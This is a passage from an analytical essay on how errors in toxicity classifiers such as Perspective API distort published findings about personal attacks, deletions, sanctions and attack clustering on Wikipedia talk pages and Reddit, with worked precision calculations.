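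Correcting each group with its own measured error rates would be less successful. Yeste and Rosso tried this with between 951 and 2,326 labelled sentences per language. The corrected differences were about the right size for manifestos and news, but the error rates were estimated so imprecisely that the method detected none of the nine differences that were significant in the experts' labels. Prediction-powered estimates did much better, but for Wikipedia they would require labelling a few thousand more comments from 2015, chosen separately from anonymous and registered editors.

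The release also includes some demographic data about the workers. A recount could use it to check whether the comparison depends on who labelled the comments, although the workers saw only the text and could not directly tell whether an author was registered.

### A threshold from an enriched collection

The comparison of editors applied a whole corpus's threshold to parts of that corpus, whereas Hua and colleagues applied a threshold from one collection to another with a very different prevalence. They chose the threshold that balanced Perspective's errors on the comments from Jigsaw's Kaggle competition, where precision was 86% and recall 84%, and then applied it to every new comment and every post that opened a conversation in WikiConv.

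The Kaggle comments contain far more toxicity than ordinary talk pages. The documentation for TensorFlow, a machine-learning library, lists 159,571 training comments and 63,978 scored test comments for the competition, each labeled by majority vote. It also points to the public toxicity labels from the Wikipedia Detox project. Cécillon, Labatut and colleagues (2020), in *WAC*, count 159,686 comments with those labels, almost the same number as in the Kaggle training set. They report that 11.5% are toxic, compared with about 1% of all Wikipedia comments, because the project deliberately sampled many comments from blocked users.

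The share of comments labeled toxic by strict majority vote is probably nearer 10%. Cécillon and colleagues report that 13.4% of comments are personal attacks, while Wulczyn and colleagues report 11.7% for nearly the same comments, so Cécillon and colleagues evidently used a looser rule, perhaps one that counts ties as attacks. If their toxicity figure is too high by the same proportion, the strict-majority share is 10.0%. The Jigsaw team that studied identity terms found a similar share, 9.6%, in its test set of Wikipedia comments.

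If 10% of the Kaggle comments are toxic, a set of 10,000 contains 1,000 toxic comments. Perspective catches 840 of them, and a precision of 86% means it also flags 137 of the 9,000 harmless comments, a false-positive rate of 1.5%. In 10,000 ordinary talk page comments with 100 toxic ones, the same error rates give 84 correct flags and about 150 false alarms. Precision falls from 86% to 36%, and Perspective flags 2.3% of the comments, more than twice the share that are toxic. Using Cécillon and colleagues' figure of 11.5% for the toxic share of the Kaggle comments, instead of 10%, lowers the precision on ordinary comments to 32%.

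WikiConv's English part contains about 127 million new comments and conversation openings, based on the published breakdown of its 212 million actions. At these rates, Perspective would have flagged about 3 million of them, about 1.9 million wrongly.

### Why precision may be better than 36%

The calculation assumes that harmless comments are equally hard to classify in both collections, which is probably too pessimistic. Many of the harmless comments in the Kaggle set came from users whom administrators had blocked, and people in a dispute write sharper comments than people discussing a footnote, so a classifier should make fewer mistakes on ordinary talk pages. If its false-positive rate there were half the Kaggle rate, precision would be 53%, and at a quarter of the Kaggle rate it would be 69%. To keep a precision of 86% at a prevalence of 1%, Perspective would need a false-positive rate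 of about 0.14%, one eleventh of its rate on the Kaggle set. The 2017 model, with a much lower recall, had a false-positive rate of 0.34% on ordinary comments.

Toxic comments may also make up more than 1% of the total, because toxicity is a broader category than personal attacks and people judge more replies toxic when they see the preceding comment. At a prevalence of 2%, the original error rates would give a precision of 53%.

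Perspective would do worse on new text if its training data overlapped with the Kaggle comments. Recall may also be lower on ordinary pages, since toxic comments from users about to be blocked for personal attacks are likely to be blatant.

The PreTox corpus provides some direct evidence. According to Cécillon and colleagues, Karan and Šnajder labelled WikiConv messages as toxic using a rule that combined a message's Perspective scores with whether someone other than its author had deleted it. On 100 messages that they checked by hand, the rule had a precision of 51%, though with so small a sample the true figure could be anywhere from about 41% to 61%. The rule differs from Hua and colleagues' threshold, so 51% can't be used as the threshold's precision. But it is well below the 86% measured on the Kaggle comments, even though the rule also used editors' decisions to delete, which makes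 it hard to believe that the 86% carried over to WikiConv.

### What false alarms do to the deletion rates

Hua and colleagues used their threshold to measure how often other editors delete toxic comments, not to estimate prevalence. Other editors deleted nearly 33% of toxic comments and over 82% of severely toxic ones within a day. Hua and colleagues concluded that Wikipedia's editors moderate toxic behaviour much more than Wulczyn and colleagues' count of warnings and blocks had suggested.

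The 33% is an average over real toxic comments and false alarms. If *P* is the precision, *d* the deletion rate for toxic comments and *b* the deletion rate for harmless comments that Perspective flagged, then

0.33 = *P* × *d* + (1 − *P*) × *b*.

The table solves this for *d*, the rate that Hua and colleagues wanted to know.

| Precision | Toxic comments deleted, if nobody deletes the false alarms | If editors delete 10% of the false alarms | If editors delete 20% of the false alarms |
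|---|---|---|---|
| 86% | 38% | 37% | 35% |
| 53% | 62% | 53% | 45% |
| 36% | 92% | 74% | 56% |

If editors delete harmless comments less often than toxic ones, false alarms make the measured deletion rate for toxic comments too low. The real rate could be more than twice the published one. This supports Hua and colleagues' conclusion that moderation was more common than earlier figures implied, but the size of the effect is very uncertain.

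The deletion rate for false alarms is the hardest number to guess. Hua and colleagues plot the rate for all comments as a background, but harmless comments that score high aren't typical. They may be obscene vandalism that attacks nobody, which editors delete quickly, or friendly swearing, which editors leave alone. If editors deleted false alarms as often as real attacks, the published 33% would be right whatever the precision. The toxic comments that Perspective missed could bring the true rate back down, since they are probably milder and editors may be less likely to delete them.

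The figure for severe toxicity is more robust. Hua and colleagues report no precision for that threshold, but the deletion rate limits how many of the flagged comments could have been false alarms. If editors deleted every severely toxic comment within a day and 10% of the false alarms, a deletion rate of 82% would require a precision of at least 80%. If they deleted 20% of the false alarms, it would require at least 77%. Most of the flagged comments must therefore have been ones editors wanted to remove, even if some were obscenities aimed at no one.

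A difference in precision could also explain part of the gap between 33% and 82%. If only 36% of the toxic flags were right and editors deleted 10% of the false alarms, they deleted 74% of the correctly flagged comments, which is not far below the 82% for severe ones. Editors probably do respond faster to worse comments, since they can see for themselves how bad a comment is, but these two numbers aren't enough to tell how much faster.

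A researcher could measure the precision directly even after Perspective closes, because Hua and colleagues released their scores with the corpus. Cécillon and colleagues have already linked WikiConv's messages to the human labels, which gave about 383,000 labelled messages in 193,000 conversations. WikiConv separates replies that the labelled collection counts as one comment, so a researcher could restrict the comparison to edits that produced one message. They could then keep only the comments from the random sample and calculate the share of those above the 2018 threshold that the workers had judged to be attacks. This would measure precision for attacks instead of toxicity, and it would depend on perhaps a few hundred flagged comments, but it wouldn't require assuming that error rates on the Kaggle comments hold for ordinary talk pages.

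## What errors on single comments do to findings about attackers and moderation

Besides counting the flagged comments, Wulczyn and colleagues checked whether a warning or block followed each one, how many flagged comments each editor had written, and whether neighbouring comments on the page were also attacks. These results depend on which comments the classifier flagged, not just how many. At the 2017 threshold, 37% of the flags were wrong, and the classifier missed an equal number of real attacks.

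In a total, a false alarm makes up for a missed attack because each counts as one. In a question about what happened next, it does so only if the same thing happened after both. Let *P* be the precision, *F* the average of whatever the researcher measures among false alarms, and *M* the same average among missed attacks. Recall equals precision at the equal-error threshold, so

average over flagged comments − average over all attacks = (1 − *P*) × (*F* − *M*).

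The errors therefore cancel only if false alarms and missed attacks are alike in whatever the finding measures. That is unlikely in general, because false alarms are typically harmless comments in strong language and missed attacks are typically hostile comments in mild language.

### Warnings and blocks

Of the flagged comments from 2015, 7.7% were followed by a warning within seven days, 7.0% by a block, and 11.3% by at least one of the two. Since many flagged comments were not attacks, Wulczyn and colleagues divided the 11.3% by the precision of 0.63 to get 17.9%, and concluded that less than a fifth of personal attacks led to any action. Few studies make such a correction. TeBlunthuis and colleagues reviewed 48 studies that used text classifiers and found that 85% reported measures such as precision or recall, but only one corrected its results for the errors.

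Of 1,000 flagged comments, 630 are attacks and 370 are false alarms. A sanction (a warning or a block) followed 113 of the 1,000. Dividing 113 by 630 gives 17.9%. This calculation assumes that no sanction followed a false alarm, and it leaves out the 370 attacks that the classifier missed. The 17.9% applies to all attacks only if sanctions followed missed attacks as often as caught ones. If no sanction followed a missed attack, the rate over all 1,000 attacks is 113 in 1,000, or 11.3%, the same as before the correction.

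The first assumption is doubtful because administrators punish many things besides attacks. Chang and Danescu-Niculescu-Mizil (2019), in *Trajectories of Blocked Community Members*, studied 6,026 Wikipedia editors after their first block for personal attacks, harassment, edit warring (repeatedly undoing one another's changes) or disruptive editing. Administrators blocked 15.4% of them again within a week. An editor who swears at no one in particular during an edit war could easily be blocked within seven days, and the 2017 method would count that block as a response to an attack.

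Attacks that the classifier misses may draw fewer sanctions than those it flags, because they are less conspicuous. Automated tools could widen the gap. TeBlunthuis and colleagues warn that errors can become systematic when moderators rely on classifiers, and mention ORES, a scoring service that Wikipedia's moderators use. If such a tool leads administrators to the same obscene comments that the attack classifier flags, sanctions will follow flagged comments more often, whether or not they are attacks. But administrators can also block a user for a calmly worded legal threat, which may contain nothing that a classifier would flag.

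The table shows how the sanction rate changes with these assumptions, keeping precision and recall at 0.63.

| Sanction rate for false alarms | Sanction rate for caught attacks | Rate for all attacks, if no sanction followed missed attacks | Rate for all attacks, if missed attacks had half the rate of caught ones | Rate for all attacks, if missed and caught attacks had the same rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
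| 0% | 17.9% | 11.3% | 14.6% | 17.9% |
| 5% | 15.0% | 9.5% | 12.2% | 15.0% |
| 10% | 12.1% | 7.6% | 9.8% | 12.1% |

The published 17.9% is the highest value in the table. The precision is also uncertain because it comes from about 148 flagged comments, and sampling error alone could put the 17.9% anywhere from about 16% to 20%. The conclusion that most attacks went without a warning or block still holds unless administrators punished attacks the classifier missed far more often than those it caught. None of these figures include attacks that other editors simply deleted, and Hua and colleagues later found such deletions to be common.

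Park, Seering and Bernstein (2022), in *Measuring the Prevalence of Anti-Social Behavior in Online Communities*, avoided both assumptions in a study of 97 large Reddit communities. They wanted to know what share of rule-breaking comments moderators removed, counting only widely accepted rules such as those against personal attacks and bigotry. They had people label a sample of the comments that moderators had removed. To find violations among the comments still online, they trained a classifier on each community's removals and flagged a comment if at least 80 of the 97 classifiers voted to remove it. Crowd workers then read a sample of the flagged comments and confirmed only about one in five as violations.

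One of the researchers also read 400 comments that the classifiers had not flagged, and about 1% were violations. In the community r/videos, the classifiers flagged about 25% of comments in one run of the calculation. If a fifth of those were violations, they made up 5% of all comments. The violations the classifiers missed added another 0.75%, so leaving them out would have lowered the count by an eighth. The 1% comes from about four comments, so the true addition could be a third as large or more than twice as large. Moderators removed 4.86% of violations in 2016–17 and 10.54% in December 2020. These rates aren't comparable with Wikipedia's, since the rules covered more than attacks and removing a comment is a different response from warning its author. Although the classifiers were wrong about four out of five comments they flagged, this did not harm the estimate, because people checked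 samples of both flagged and unflagged comments.

### One-time and repeat attackers

By the classifier's count, almost 80% of all attacks in 2015 came from over 9,000 editors who wrote fewer than five each. Another 34 editors wrote more than 20 each and accounted for almost 9%. Wulczyn and colleagues concluded that most attacks did not come from a few malicious users, though dealing with those 34 would bring significant progress.

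False alarms make attacks look spread across more editors than they are. If the classifier flagged 0.34% of the harmless comments among the 2.2 million from 2015, about 7,500 of its roughly 16,700 flags were false alarms. That is 45% of flags, compared with 37% in the labelled sample, because attacks were somewhat rarer in 2015. If every harmless comment carried the same risk, an editor who wrote 100 of them in the year had a 29% chance of at least one false alarm, but less than a 5% chance of two or more. Most editors wrongly counted as attackers would therefore appear to have attacked only once.

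Suppose that ten people write ten attacks each. The classifier catches 63 of the 100 attacks and also flags harmless comments by 37 other people. The total is still 100, but there now seem to be 47 attackers, 37 of whom attacked once. The ten real attackers appear to have written about six attacks each, or 63% of the total instead of all of it. Missed attacks add to the effect by making repeat attackers seem to attack less often. On Wikipedia, an editor with seven real attacks would average between four and five flags, and would often fall into the group with fewer than five.

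The published figures limit how much of the pattern false alarms can explain. Even if all 7,500 false alarms fell on editors with fewer than five flags, about 5,900 of that group's roughly 13,400 flags would be real attacks, or 64% of the 9,200 attacks that the classifier caught. The 34 most frequent attackers' share of attacks would rise from 9% to about 16%. If the missed attacks were spread among editors like the caught ones, most attacks still came from people who made only a few. The number of attackers is much less certain. At the extreme, if each false alarm had landed on a different editor who never attacked anyone, thousands of the 9,000 people counted as attackers would be innocent.

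A few of the 34 editors might be innocent too. At the average false-positive rate, an editor who wrote 6,000 harmless comments in a year would get about 20 false alarms. Wulczyn and colleagues don't report how many comments the 34 wrote. Reading their roughly 1,500 flagged comments would take a few days and show which editors, if any, are innocent. Anyone who wanted to act against them would have to read those comments anyway.

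The finding about very active editors is weaker. Editors who wrote more than 100 comments in 2015 contributed over 60% of all comments and 30% of the flagged ones, which Wulczyn and colleagues present as a notable share of the attacks. But at a false-positive rate of 0.34%, about 4,500 of the roughly 5,000 flags on these editors' 1.3 million comments would be false alarms, and their share of the correctly flagged attacks would be about 5%. At 0.27%, a lower rate considered for registered editors in the comparison with anonymous editors, their share would be about 15%. The share is this sensitive to the false-positive rate because the classifier flagged only 0.38% of the group's comments, barely more than it would flag if they had made no attacks.

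If editors who wrote five comments or fewer also had a false-positive rate of 0.34%, they would account for about three quarters of the caught attacks instead of almost half. That would contradict the paper's statement that less than half of attacks come from people with little prior participation. But the rate may well be higher among newcomers, whose test edits and vandalism can look like abuse, so their true share is probably between the two figures.

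Wulczyn and colleagues also found that the chance of a warning or block rises with the number of attacks an editor has made, and that a new attack is more likely to lead to a block if administrators have blocked the editor before. They suggest that administrators may be watching these editors more closely, or that the editors may be attacking more often or more viciously. The same pattern could also appear if the classifier is more precise for editors with a record than for others. In the Reddit check by Kumar and colleagues, 72% of flagged comments were toxic if the account had also posted an extremely high-scoring comment, compared with 29% for other accounts. Suppose the same precisions held on Wikipedia, and administrators punished 20% of real attacks, regardless of who wrote them, and no false alarms. Sanctions would then follow 14% of flagged comments by editors with a record and 6%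 of those by other editors, even though administrators treated both groups alike.

### Attacks next to other attacks

To see whether attacks cluster, Wulczyn and colleagues looked at the *n* comments before and the *n* comments after each comment on the same page, and calculated the share that the classifier had flagged.

| Comments on each side | Flagged neighbours of unflagged comments | Flagged neighbours of flagged comments | Ratio |
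|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.7% | 15.6% | 22 |
| 3 | 0.7% | 10.6% | 15 |
| 5 | 0.8% | 8.3% | 10 |

Comments right next to a flagged one were 22 times as likely to be flagged as those next to an unflagged one. The paper takes this as a strong sign that attacks cluster, perhaps because one provokes another, and suggests that moderators could prevent many attacks by stepping in early.

If the classifier's errors on neighbouring comments are unrelated, they hide part of the clustering. Only 63% of flagged comments are real attacks, and the classifier catches only 63% of the attacks next to them, so the measured share is about 40% of the true one. Correcting the measured 15.6% for these errors, and for false alarms among the neighbours, gives an estimate that about 38% of the comments next to a real attack were attacks themselves. The true clustering would then be more than twice as strong as published.

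Errors shared by neighbouring comments have the opposite effect. On the talk page of an article about a slur, several editors in a row may have to write the word, and the classifier may flag all their comments. Similarly, an editor who complains "you called me an idiot" repeats the insult, and the classifier may flag both the original comment and the complaint. *NLP Systems That Can't Tell Use from Mention Censor Counterspeech* (2024) describes the mention of toxic phrases as an established source of false alarms. Quoted attacks counted as attacks in the 2017 labels, so a flag on the complaint may agree with them, but one insult is still counted as a cluster of two attacks.

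Quotation may be too rare to matter much. *Assessing How Hate, Counterspeech, and Toxicity Affect Hate Group Newcomers* (2024) tested this on Reddit replies that argue against hate speech. Removing the quoted passages and replacing common slurs with the word "person" left the average toxicity of the replies almost unchanged. But that result is an average from another site. Even if quotation is rare, it would affect a measure of neighbouring comments more than an average if it always put two flagged comments next to each other.

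If real attacks did not cluster at all, about 0.9% of the comments next to them would be flagged, as on any page. For shared errors to raise the average for all flagged comments to 15.6%, about 41% of the comments next to false alarms would then have to be flagged, by a rough calculation. That might be true on the talk page of an article about a slur, but it is unlikely across Wikipedia, so at least some of the clustering is probably real.

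Double counting is harder to rule out, because it affects real attacks too. If an editor restores their own deleted insult, it counts as two neighbouring attacks. Someone who posts three insults in a row also produces a cluster, even if nobody else replies.

The table's averages for one, three and five comments on each side imply that about 16% of the comments next to a flagged comment were flagged too, compared with about 8% of those two or three comments away and about 5% of those four or five away. These estimates ignore flagged comments near the beginning or end of a page, which have fewer neighbours. The steep fall suggests that something happens in the course of a conversation, such as retaliation, because the share would be the same at every distance if some pages just attracted more abuse than others. But quotation, restored insults and strings of comments by one author would also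 make the share fall with distance. Even four or five comments away, the share is about six times the ordinary rate, as would happen if heated topics drew attacks. If the topic causes the attacks, stopping the first one might not prevent the next.

### Having people confirm the flags

*Conversations Gone Awry* (Zhang, Chang and colleagues, 2018) studied how civil discussions on Wikipedia talk pages turn into personal attacks. The researchers' questions depended on single comments, so they used the classifier only to find possible attacks and had people decide which ones were attacks.

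"Conversations Gone Awry" started with about 50 million conversations and scored the comments with Perspective API. A conversation became a candidate if the suspected attack scored 0.6 or more and followed at least two comments, all scoring below 0.4. The attacker also had to be one of the two people who began the conversation. For comparison, the paper used conversations in which every comment scored below 0.4. Leaving out scores between 0.4 and 0.6 kept many doubtful comments out of both groups.

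Three crowd workers then read each candidate conversation, with the suspected attack highlighted, and said whether it was a personal attack and whom it targeted. The researchers kept a conversation only if all three saw an attack on another participant, which reduced 3,218 candidates to 435, or 14%. In a second round, workers read the conversations in sections of three comments to check that nobody had been rude before the attack, and that the comparison conversations were civil throughout. This removed another 30 pairs. With the 232 attacks that the researchers had confirmed themselves, the final collection has 1,270 conversations, half of which end in an attack. Each of these is paired with a civil conversation from the same talk page, so a quarrelsome topic can't explain the difference between the two halves.

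A researcher who had trusted the Perspective API scores would have built a collection in which about six of every seven conversations failed the study's definition. The 14% that passed is not the API's precision at a threshold of 0.6, because a single dissenter among three workers was enough to reject a conversation, and attacks on outsiders or groups did not count. In the 2017 study, a majority of ten workers decided the labels. The rejected conversations included vandalism ("Wikipedia SUCKS!") and uncivil disagreement. Some of the high-scoring comments were sarcastic or self-deprecating and used foul language to be friendly.

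Conversations that opened with direct questions, or with sentences beginning with "you", more often ended in a confirmed attack, while greetings, thanks and hedged wording were more common in those that stayed civil. Participants' edit counts and anonymity predicted the outcome no better than chance (51.2% accuracy). This doesn't contradict the higher rate of attacks in anonymous comments, because the collection leaves out anyone who opens with an insult.

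In the confirmation step, people removed false alarms but never saw attacks that scored below 0.6, and Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that they may have missed subtler attacks. Their findings therefore apply to attacks that Perspective API could recognise. Because they chose equal numbers of conversations with and without attacks, the collection also can't show how common attacks are.

The method could be extended at a moderate cost. Chang and Danescu-Niculescu-Mizil (2019), in *Trouble on the Horizon*, used the same procedure to expand the collection to 4,188 conversations. For a second collection, from the Reddit community ChangeMyView, they used neither classifiers nor crowd workers, and counted a conversation as derailed if moderators had removed a comment for rudeness or hostility. They note that some conversations labelled civil may contain rude comments that moderators overlooked.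 Park and colleagues studied moderators who removed only between one in twenty and one in ten violations, and if ChangeMyView's moderators are as selective, the mislabelling could be a serious problem. A collection labelled this way also can't be used to measure how many attacks go unpunished, because it counts only the punished ones.

Researchers now use these collections to build systems that warn moderators before a conversation turns hostile, where errors again affect individual people. *Conversations Gone Awry, But Then?* (Tran, Gangavarapu and colleagues, 2025) compared 13 models on a larger ChangeMyView collection, also half derailed and half civil. The most accurate model warned in 76% of the conversations that derailed and in 34% of those that stayed civil. If one conversation in a hundred derailed, only about 2% of its warnings would be right. *Wait! There's a Way Out* (Kim, Nguyen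 and Danescu-Niculescu-Mizil, 2026) attributes part of the false-alarm problem to models that warn as soon as a conversation looks tense, without considering that it may recover. Its method makes the decision to warn a separate step, which substantially reduced false alarms without making the forecasts less accurate.
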